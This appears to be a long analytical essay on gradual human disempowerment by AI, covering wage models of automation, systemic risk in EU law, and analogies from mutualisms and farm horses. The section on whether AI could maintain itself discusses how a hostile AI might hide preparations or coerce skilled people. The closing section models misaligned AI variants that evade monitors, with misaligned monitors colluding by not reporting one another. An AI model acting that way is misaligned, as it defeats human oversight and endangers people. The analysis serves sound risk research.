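Wages peak when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks. They reach their lowest point at 91 per cent, before automation is complete, because too few tasks are then left to occupy everyone and some people go back to working alongside machines. If tasks complement each other more strongly, wages fall later and more suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, total wages drop by about 85 per cent once machines can do roughly 83 per cent of tasks.

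The final wage in the table is the same as the wage with no automation. This is consistent with Restrepo's proof, because he compares AGI with an economy that has no computing. But a worker used to a wage of 4.7 would have lost almost four-fifths of it. The final wage also depends on the assumption that one worker equals one unit of capital, which Korinek and Suh chose to keep the model simple.

The table holds capital fixed. In reality, automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and workers become scarce again relative to machines. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages can grow forever if the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year, and they collapse if it shrinks faster. If machines become able to do everything, wages collapse however much people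 invest.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. In the first, machines learn to do about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at roughly 2 per cent. In the second, machines can do all tasks after 20 years. Wages rise slightly but collapse before then, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. In the third, full automation takes only 5 years, and wages collapse after about 3. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over many tasks but others remain out of reach, so wages collapse and then begin to recover around the ninth year. The simulations are not forecasts, since the 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

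The transition in Restrepo's model is gentler on workers if computing is scarce. Firms then automate a task only when they have enough computing to make it worthwhile, so total wages rise throughout and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a worker's wage can fall suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with her skills could do.

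### A falling labour share and a falling wage

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and the average wage is that share multiplied by output per worker. In the table, the share falls in every row. The wage rises almost fivefold as the share falls from 100 to 65 per cent, and then both fall together. A falling share therefore does not by itself show that workers are becoming poorer.

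Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that recent automation has been in the range where more automation raises wages. The US labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. They estimate that the long-run decline in the labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because it came with a larger rise in output. They also estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the US share (from 60 to 59.4 per cent, for example) raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent. They find that a lower share would also raise average wages in the other eleven rich countries they studied.

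These estimates assume competitive markets. Autor and Kausik point out that if labor's share of income falls because firms gain market power, wages should fall too. Their theory also implies that wages peak at a certain share, and that workers become poorer if the share drops below it. Their data come only from economies in which machines did part of the work.

The same problem affects *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which finds that AI lowers wages only if it can replace labour much more easily than existing estimates suggest. Below that threshold, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. But the existing estimates describe earlier technology, and an AI that could do every job would be a far closer substitute for a worker than any machine in the historical data.

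If the labour share approached zero while wages stayed high, people would be disempowered in relative terms, at least if they owned no capital. They would be disempowered in absolute terms only if wages fell below the cost of living and they had no other income.

### New tasks and remaining bottlenecks

Automation has destroyed many jobs in the past, and new ones have replaced them. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 model of this process, automation takes tasks away from workers while innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains that the economy in this model partly corrects itself. Workers who lose their jobs compete for the remaining ones and push wages down, so firms save less by automating and do less of it. Cheap labour also makes it more profitable to invent new tasks for people. Automation and new tasks can therefore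 advance together, and workers can keep a role in the economy.

New tasks can support wages only if people are better than machines at them when they first appear. Korinek and Suh doubt this would hold with AGI, because new jobs usually recombine old abilities. For example, writing prompts for an AI was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what to ask for, writing the request, and reading and judging the answer. An AI that could already do each of these could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

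The self-correction could also protect jobs without protecting living standards. *The AI Layoff Trap* considers a case in which wages fall nearly to the cost of AI, so workers who keep their jobs can no longer afford to buy much. Each firm still automates more than is good for firms as a group, because most of the spending lost when it replaces workers would have gone to other firms.

A stronger reply is that a few essential tasks might stay beyond machines for a very long time. In Korinek and Suh's model, again with an elasticity of 0.5, if machines can do 99 per cent of tasks and capital is practically unlimited, the wage could approach 10,000 times its level without automation, because everything except the last 1 per cent of tasks would be abundant. If machines could do that last 1 per cent as well, the wage would fall back to its level without automation. A forecast that AI will do "nearly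 all" work is therefore not enough to predict low wages.

The argument for high wages is strong while some necessary tasks still require people, but the more those tasks are worth, the more firms will spend on automating them. Only people who could do those tasks would earn the high wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled can earn more and more while everyone else's wage falls to the return on capital.

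### Competition for land and energy

Smith's argument has an exception, which he illustrates with horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that didn't save them when motor vehicles arrived, because the land and human effort that went into keeping them had become more valuable in other uses. People and AI both need energy. If AI's owners could turn more energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. A limited supply of computing therefore protects human workers only if something other than energy limits it.

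Competition for land could also make food unaffordable. Suppose a field could either feed one person or hold a data centre that earned $100 a day. The rent would rise to about $100 a day, and someone who earned $60 a day couldn't afford the food grown there, even if that was twice her old wage.

Matthew Barnett developed the argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025. He treats AGIs as additional workers. If their number grows faster than the supply of factories, roads and railways, each worker has less to work with and wages fall. Investment can eventually fix this, but it can't create more land. In his model, output depends on labour L, capital K, land W and technology A:

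output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n and land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c), where c is land's share of income. If that share is a tenth, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital cuts the wage in half, and a millionfold increase cuts it to a quarter. These declines are small relative to the growth, and better technology could easily outweigh them for a long time. Wages would fall further if land received a larger share of income.

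Barnett agrees that technology could keep wages high for many years, but he expects this to end eventually because technology can't improve forever. Even 1 per cent growth in productivity a year would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, adding more AGIs lowers wages. In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence because workers die and labour becomes scarce. AGIs that need less energy than a person would remove that floor.

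Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The argument about the limits of technology supports the direction of the longer forecast, but it is little help in judging whether those limits matter within a century. Both forecasts cover only wages, which don't determine welfare on their own because people may have other income. Barnett later made this point in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written with two co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They predict that wages will collapse while most people become much better off.

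Korinek and Suh also find that scarce resources hold down wages. When they add a resource in fixed supply that receives a tenth of income, wages in their slow-automation case peak after about 10 years instead of growing forever, and after 25 years workers are no scarcer than machines. When they instead let AI automate research, technology improves so quickly that wages rise even after machines can do everything. They did not combine the two, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

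Smith has kept his main claim but changed his emphasis. In 2024 he thought governments would probably stop AI from taking the energy people need. He wasn't sure they would have to, because chip factories were so expensive, with costs doubling every four years, that computing might stay scarce. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. He now says the economic danger is that AI could take the land and energy people need, and he favours some legal limit on data centres. High wages would then depend partly on whether governments were willing to impose one.

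### Work that buyers want a person to do

All of these models treat an AI's work as a perfect substitute for a person's if it is good enough, but buyers may prefer work done by a person. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their income in a "relational sector", where part of the value of a product or service is that a human provided it. Examples include live performance, hospitality and personal care. He compares this shift to the earlier movement of workers from farms to factories and offices.

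Such work could escape Restrepo's limit on wages, because no amount of computing could supply the human part. If people spent 5 per cent of their income on it and the economy grew a thousandfold, the workers who provided it would together earn fifty times the entire income of the old economy.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people pay more for scarce goods. According to Fortune (2026), Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people were willing to pay about twice as much for an identical good when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, the premium shrank sharply if AI had helped to make the product, because people saw it as easy to reproduce. These results suggest one reason human work might keep its value, but they do not show how much of their income people in a far richer society would spend on human services.

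Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh's model includes "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, and they find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But they warn that it could become hard to justify human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer, and that people might not be able to tell a robot priest from a human one. The preference seems more likely to last where customers specifically want a human involved, as in a chess match between people, than where they mainly want a result.

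The income of people who do this work also depends on how much others spend on it. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing. If they put most of it into building more computing, the sector could be small even in a very rich economy. Musicians and waiters might earn a good living from it, but a strike by them would not stop power stations or chip factories.

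## Whether harm to humans is harm to the system

If musicians and waiters could strike without stopping a power station, harm to them would not be systemic in the sense used so far. "Systemic" also has two other meanings in writing on AI. Some researchers use it for harm that a whole society produces without anyone intending it, and European law uses it for certain risks from the most advanced AI models. Harm can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. For example, an automated economy might slowly make food too expensive for most people without anyone intending it, even while output rose.

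### Why economies and cultures have served people

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues that social systems serve people largely because they need them has six steps.

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they supply the work and thought that the systems need.
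3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so one that stops serving people can make the others worse.
6. If many systems drift in this way together, people become disempowered and may eventually be unable to survive.

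The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output and pay for work about 60 per cent. The economy is therefore mostly people producing things for other people. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, whether or not they care about her.

One view is that culture evolves. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and useful ones often spread further because the communities that adopt them do well. A custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community loses out to others. This limit on harmful customs could weaken if AI systems created ideas and passed them on without human help.

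Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney is at most a faint sign of a culture that no longer needs people to spread it.

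Kulveit and colleagues also say that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. They acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, and that human trafficking is still widespread. A system that needs human labour in general can mistreat or kill a great many people and still survive for a long time. Dependence on people limited how many of them a system could harm before it collapsed, but it never protected everyone. The argument requires only that this limit existed and that it came from people being needed.

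### How much output would fall

Mohseni's measure of independence, θ, makes the third step testable. If people can no longer do their part and nothing else changes, output falls by the fraction 1 − θ. At θ = 0.2 the loss is 80 per cent, and whoever runs the economy has an overwhelming reason to keep people fit for work. At θ = 0.95 the loss is 5 per cent, about as bad as a serious recession.

The test assumes that people keep their share of resources after they stop working. Suppose θ is 0.95 and people use 10 per cent of all resources. While they work, the AI's output is 0.90κ, where κ is its capability. If they all fall ill and keep their share, output drops to 0.855κ, which is the 5 per cent loss. If they die, or if someone takes their resources when they stop working, output rises to 0.95κ. Harming them would then benefit the system even though their work was useful. This happens whenever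 people's share of resources is larger than 1 − θ.

A small loss can be worth preventing if preventing it takes few resources. At θ = 0.95, the AI would give up as much as 5 per cent of resources to keep human help. In an economy a hundred times the size of today's, that share might be enough to feed and house everyone very well, unless land or energy had become too scarce.

The labour share doesn't measure 1 − θ. American workers receive roughly 60 per cent of national income, but if they all stopped working, output would fall by nearly 100 per cent. Wages depend on what one more hour of work adds, whereas the test concerns the loss of every hour at once. The labour share equals 1 − θ in Restrepo's model of a very large AI economy, but not in an economy with a few essential tasks that only people can do. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that harm to people no longer harms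 the system.

The test also treats humanity as a single worker. Suppose θ is 0.2, but ten thousand engineers do all the work that AI can't. Output would fall by 80 per cent if an epidemic killed those engineers, but it wouldn't fall at all if the epidemic killed only other people. So an AI may depend heavily on some humans without depending on most of them.

### Whether firms need human customers

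One common objection is that firms would still need people as customers, even if they no longer needed them as workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect household spending to fall as wages disappear, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. But firms could sell to other firms instead. Kulveit's group cites Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who in 2023 described a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because it is faster. A chip factory could sell to a data centre, which could sell computing to a mining company, which could sell metal to the chip factory. These companies would all have customers but no commercial reason to protect people.

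Someone would still have to want the loop to grow, such as an owner who wants more wealth, a state that wants a stronger army, or an AI with an insatiable goal. If the owners wanted only ordinary consumer goods, a loop that made none would be useless to them. The objection is right that production has to serve somebody's wants, but that somebody could be a very small group.

Giving people money to spend would not make them valuable to firms either. Suppose a bakery pays $100 in tax, the government gives the money to people without jobs, and they spend it on bread. The bakery has its $100 back but has given away $100 worth of bread. When the same people had jobs, they produced something in exchange for what they ate.

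The objection is more persuasive in the short run, because a sudden drop in spending leaves factories idle and bankrupts firms. Even then, *The AI Layoff Trap* showed that damage to firms as a group does not stop individual firms from contributing to it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects on consumers to be uneven. Goods that require a lot of land, energy or materials could become too expensive for most people or disappear from the market, and some people might be unable to pay rent. Goods that consist mainly of cheap AI thinking, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters, could still be abundant.

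### Whether AI could maintain itself

A second objection concerns an AI that tries to kill everyone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly dropping dead. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replies that the AI would probably doom itself as well, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and the supply chain that replaces them is among the most complicated ever built. Each stage depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is held only by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship.

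In terms of the output test, the post argues that θ is still close to zero. It then considers how an AI might get round this. The AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it would risk its survival if it relied on those skills without testing them. The tests would be hard to hide, because people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but they are numerous and live all over the world. An AI that didn't care about surviving could ignore these obstacles, but it might have no long-term goals, and then it would have less reason to seize the world's resources.

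A reader commented that the AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question was how long. The reader thought the post had overlooked partial solutions that an AI trying to solve the problem would find. For instance, if it could keep the power on, its existing chips would give it several years to rebuild the supply chain. The value of θ depends on how long the system has to adjust. It could be near zero in the week after people disappeared and much higher five years later.

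The maintenance argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI as dependent on people as today's systems would kill them all, but a much weaker reason to feel safe later. AI Impacts expects an AI's preparations to reveal its intentions, but companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate power stations and chip factories. They may build and test this automation openly, years before any AI has a reason to use it against people. The argument also doesn't apply to people whose work the supply chain doesn't need.

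### Harm without a culprit

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "systemic" for threats that emerge as AI becomes part of larger social systems and that "no single actor intended". Responsibility for these threats is spread across many people and organisations, so the usual ways of holding someone to account don't work well.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. In the sudden case, one very capable AI causes the catastrophe by a fairly direct route. In the gradual case, many parties contribute unintentionally, and their actions interact in ways that are hard to trace. His precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Investigators traced it to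 one very large sell order and to the trading algorithms that sold in response. The crash itself took minutes but followed a years-long move to automated trading. The precedent is limited evidence about a lasting loss of control because prices recovered almost immediately.

Chin also explains that such harm is hard to prevent at its source because the hazard is AI that is good at many things, which is what most people want from it. Most safeguards therefore have to come later, in how society uses AI and supports people who lose their work.

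A system can harm people in this way without damaging itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its economic power to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. The companies used the same connections that many people might expect to keep the economy, culture and the state in check, since states regulate companies and public opinion restrains states.

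Attempts to fix one system can also make people more dependent on another. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now live on payments from a government they used to fund, which shifts leverage from them to the government. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI content similarly gives it more power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state would reduce that danger, but it would leave the state more exposed to whatever AI had led voters to believe.

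All of this can happen without anyone planning it. An employer must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers but has few equivalent costs for AI. Students avoid training for jobs they expect machines to take, so firms find fewer skilled people and have even more reason to automate. AI companies resist rules that would reduce their profits, and governments want the technology before their rivals have it.

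Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that these pressures exist and can reinforce one another. They do not measure how strong the pressures are or establish whether opposing ones might outweigh them. They propose indicators that could help, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

### Risks that accumulate

Kasirzadeh is also concerned with harm that has no single cause, but in her account it ends in a breakdown. Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed much of the public's trust, and governments watch their citizens closely. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments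 struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have ended civilisation on its own, but together they left society too weak to survive the attack.

In this scenario, harm to people is harm to the system, because restoring order still depends on people cooperating, and distrust and division hold back the recovery. The worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions thrive while people lose everything, requires far more independent AI. The two accounts fit different values of θ, although they are often grouped together.

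Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

### Whether people would resist

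In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička faults both accounts for leaving out opposition and explains how it could arise. People act on their beliefs about a technology even when those beliefs are wrong, just as a false rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. They also organise, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent protests against AI include hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and industrial action by the Writers Guild of America in 2023. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

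He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Early decisions can last a long time, as Britain's 1846 choice of a standard railway gauge did. He therefore expects many branching paths rather than a single slide towards disempowerment.

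His central proposal is that the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity". If enough people believed that AI was about to make them powerless, their response could slow, redirect or stop its development.

Jedlička goes too far when he charges that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. She also leaves open when corrective forces could no longer contain a crisis. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

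The best reply to him uses the output test. His examples of resistance all come from economies that needed human workers. A general strike threatens 80 per cent of output at θ = 0.2 but only 5 per cent at θ = 0.95. Past protests are therefore weak evidence of how much protest could achieve once AI was largely independent. This doesn't defeat his argument, because a social singularity could come early, while refusing to work would still hurt everyone else. Voters could also restrict AI at any value of θ, provided the government still obeyed elections. Whether people keep their influence may depend on whether they become alarmed before they lose most of their leverage.

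Differences between countries raise a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues accept that some countries might hold back from AI to protect their people's influence, but warn that the most powerful economies could then be the ones whose people had the least influence. Jedlička is right that disempowerment need not happen everywhere at once, but a cautious country may find it hard to stay cautious if its rivals become much stronger.

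### What European law counts as systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a risk can be systemic whether or not it reduces economic output. In the European Commission's *Article 3* text, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to their customers.

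A slow loss of human influence would clearly affect society as a whole, and it could spread at scale because thousands of firms can use the same model. It is less clear that the loss would depend on the most advanced capabilities, as the definition requires. A firm may be able to replace its accountant with a cheap, ordinary model, and Kulveit and colleagues say the process needs no single breakthrough. But AI that could do nearly all human work would probably appear first among the most advanced models, so the last stage of the process might meet the definition even if the early stages didn't.

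Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, gives examples of systemic risk, including harm to democratic processes and economic security, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or community. The chain reaction is close to Kasirzadeh's scenario. The examples less clearly cover a loss of influence that happens without such an event.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks and identify any others themselves. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably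 direct, modify, or shut down a model". The accountant's firm has not lost control in this sense, because it can switch off its bookkeeping software whenever it likes.

Under the code, developers looking for other risks are supposed to consider economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power, so a developer could conclude that its model contributes to a slow loss of human influence. The code also lists six features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. Slow disempowerment has four of them, because it grows with a model's capabilities and with its reach, can trigger further risks, and is hard to reverse. It lacks the other two, which are happening quickly and being set off by a small number of actors or events.

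The code's greater weakness is that each developer assesses only its own models. If people lose influence because of the combined effect of all AI systems, every developer could reasonably conclude that its own contribution was acceptable. Developers can also treat a new model as safe for a particular risk if it is no more capable than an accepted one and creates no materially different danger. This is sensible for a risk such as help with building weapons, but it works less well for a risk that grows each time another firm replaces its staff with an equally capable model.

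The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, divides the subject differently. Its systemic risks include effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Computer Weekly reports that, according to the document, early evidence suggests junior jobs in fields such as writing and translation are the most exposed. Relying on AI can also weaken memory and critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. The report lists loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, under malfunctions, and in February it judged that existing systems were not capable enough to cause it. Under this scheme, the accountant's dismissal is a labour-market effect rather than a loss of control, because the software that replaced her is doing what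 the firm wants.

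## Evidence from biology and from working animals

Every economy so far has needed people, so nobody has observed how people would fare in one that didn't. But many species have lived in partnerships that one side later stopped needing, and American farmers once needed millions of horses. These cases help to test the idea, shared by Mohseni and by Kulveit and colleagues, that good treatment often ends when one side no longer needs the other.

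### Bacteria that stop supplying nitrogen

Soybeans and other legumes get nitrogen from soil bacteria called rhizobia, which live in nodules, small lumps on the plant's roots. The plant feeds the bacteria in return. Producing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to multiply, and one plant usually houses several strains. A strain that produced no nitrogen could therefore live off a plant that other strains supplied.

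In 2003 the biologist Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested how soybeans respond to such bacteria. They surrounded some nodules with argon and oxygen instead of air, which cut nitrogen production to about 1 per cent of normal. They tested whole plants, half of a plant's roots and single nodules, repeating each comparison with ordinary air six to twelve times. The bacteria in the treated nodules reproduced about half as well as those in ordinary air. Within 48 hours the treated nodules were letting in less oxygen, which is probably how the plant held back the bacteria's growth. A shortage of nitrogen for the bacteria's own use doesn't explain the difference, because even 1 per cent of normal production was enough for their numbers to quadruple during the ten-day test on single nodules.

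The plants in this experiment still needed nitrogen, so their situation is more like that of an employer whose employee stops working than one who has replaced an employee with software. Kiers (2006) came closer to replacement by also giving plants nitrate, a form of nitrogen they can take directly from the soil. Plants with this outside supply penalised poor suppliers more severely.

*Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms* (Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile, 2016) combined the results of many studies on land and in the sea. When nutrients became plentiful, plants and algae almost always gained at the expense of their partners, such as root fungi and corals. The side that gained was the one that could now get elsewhere what its partner had been supplying. It was not always the larger side, since the algae are far smaller than the corals they live in. This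 fits Mohseni's result that independence affects the bargain but capability alone does not.

### How partnerships end

*Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), by the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms, reviewed the evolutionary family trees of species whose ancestors had lived in mutualisms. It found that partners had seldom turned into parasites, but that species in many groups had gone back to living on their own. Of the four endings for humans, this return to living alone looks more like neglect than attack.

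Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) studied when plants abandon the fungi that bring them phosphorus (*Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*). They used records for 3,736 plant species to reconstruct more than 350 million years of evolution, and estimated that plants had lost this partnership only about 25 times. The loss lasted only if the plant had another way to get nutrients, such as a different fungus or the ability to catch insects. Some plants gained the substitute before losing the fungi, while others lost the fungi first and then rapidly evolved a substitute. The pattern held even when the researchers assumed that a quarter of their records were wrong.

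A partnership can evidently last for a very long time if neither side can replace the other. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because evolution produced substitutes for the fungi rarely and without planning, while companies are deliberately designing substitutes for human work. The fungi also still had other partners, since most plants continued to need them. People whom AI no longer needed could work for one another, but only if they still had the land and energy to do so.

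An even older partnership ended in a similar way. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in most complex cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* had no mitochondrion. Many organisms that live without oxygen have shrunken mitochondria that produce little or no energy but still help make iron–sulphur clusters, which cells need for many proteins. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that did this job, and then lost the mitochondrion. Until then, that one remaining task seems to have been enough to preserve the mitochondrion, much as a few tasks that only people can do keep wages high in Korinek and Suh's model.

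Dependence can also become a handicap in a crisis. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that relied on each other for amino acids until conditions that threatened both partners led the partnership to break down. The paper suggests that self-sufficiency may be the best response when relying on a partner makes it harder to adapt. An army at war might similarly have reason to stop waiting for human decisions, even if it waited for them in peacetime.

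### What happened to American horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States rose from 21.5 million in 1900 to 26.5 million in 1915, seven years after Ford introduced the Model T, and then fell to 3.1 million by 1960 (Kilby, 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors over the same period.

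| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

Farms stopped needing horses even though horses were as strong in 1960 as in 1915. Their numbers had grown until 1915, and for years they worked alongside tractors, because early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could do both went on sale in 1924, yet in 1940 about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Neither the earlier growth in numbers nor the long period of shared work was a sign that horses would remain necessary.

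Horses also took up a lot of land. Feed for horses and mules used about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to produce food and fibre for people. As Smith pointed out, a horse could therefore cost more than it was worth even if it still did some useful work.

Many of the surplus horses and mules became pet food. According to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), the number that federally inspected plants slaughtered for animal food was equal to 6 per cent of the fall in the number on farms in 1940 and 49 per cent in 1956. Slaughter peaked at 357,000 animals in 1952. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered between 1940 and 1958, while the number on farms fell by about 11 million.

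Csorba does not record what happened to the others, but many probably died of old age while farmers bred too few foals to replace them. The population fell by 88 per cent between 1915 and 1960, but this averages only about 5 per cent a year, so a fall in breeding could account for much of the decline without anyone intending to eliminate the animals.

Horse numbers later recovered because people enjoyed riding. Kilby reports an industry group's estimate of 9.2 million horses in 2003, about a third of the 1915 total for horses and mules. Numbers then fell. The same group's figure for 2017 was 7.2 million, according to EquiManagement's *Trends in the Equine Industry*, and USDA counts of horses and ponies on farms fell from 4.0 million in 2007 to 3.6 million in 2012. The recession of 2008–2009 may explain part of the decline, since horses kept for pleasure are a luxury.

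The government also keeps some horses that nobody uses. A 1971 law protects wild horses on federal land, where herds can double every five years. Officials limit their numbers by removing some animals and giving others birth control. Until December 2004, the government kept removed horses for life if nobody adopted them. To save the cost of lifetime care, a new law then allowed it to sell them without restrictions. In 2005, about half of the programme's $39.6 million budget still went on horses and burros in holding facilities. In this case, the promise of lifetime care lasted only until the cost became unwelcome, but whether people would keep such a promise to other people, or an AI would keep one to humans, is a separate question.

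### Unequal partnerships that last

Some very unequal partnerships survive. Nearly all complex cells still have mitochondria, and farmers still keep cattle and chickens. Mohseni says these relationships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most of the original mitochondrial genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which gives the cell control over its mitochondria. Domestication similarly gives people much control over how animals breed and live.

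Control alone doesn't explain why the weaker partner survives. Farmers controlled horse breeding both before and after they bought tractors, and this control made it easy to reduce the number of horses. Mitochondria and cattle survive mainly because cells and farmers still need them, and pet horses survive because their owners like them. Control determines how the weaker partner lives. A dairy cow is very valuable to a farmer but has no say in when she breeds or how long she lives.

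A mitochondrion can't live outside a cell, but people lived without AI until recently and could do so again if they kept enough land and skills. Unlike working horses, people also decide for themselves whether to have children. A fall in demand for human work would therefore not reduce the population as it did with horses, unless people became too poor to raise children or somebody took that decision away from them.

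### How selfish AI variants could spread

People can also domesticate AI systems by breeding them to be useful and harmless. Developers constantly copy, modify and retire AI systems, so how AI treats humans may depend on which variants become common. Mohseni models a competition between two kinds of AI. Aligned variants leave humans a share of the resources they control. Misaligned variants leave humans nothing, but they lose part of their resources if monitors catch them. Each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps.

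Suppose aligned variants leave humans a share of 0.3 and so keep 0.7. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with a probability of 0.9 and take half of its resources. Its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it keeps 0.55 on average. It grows more slowly than the aligned variants and dies out. In general, misaligned variants spread if

penalty × chance of detection < share left to humans

The result changes if AI systems do the monitoring. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned variants, so the chance of detection falls as misaligned variants become more common.

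| Misaligned share of AI population | Chance of detection | Misaligned variants keep | Aligned variants keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 33.3% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.775 | 0.70 |

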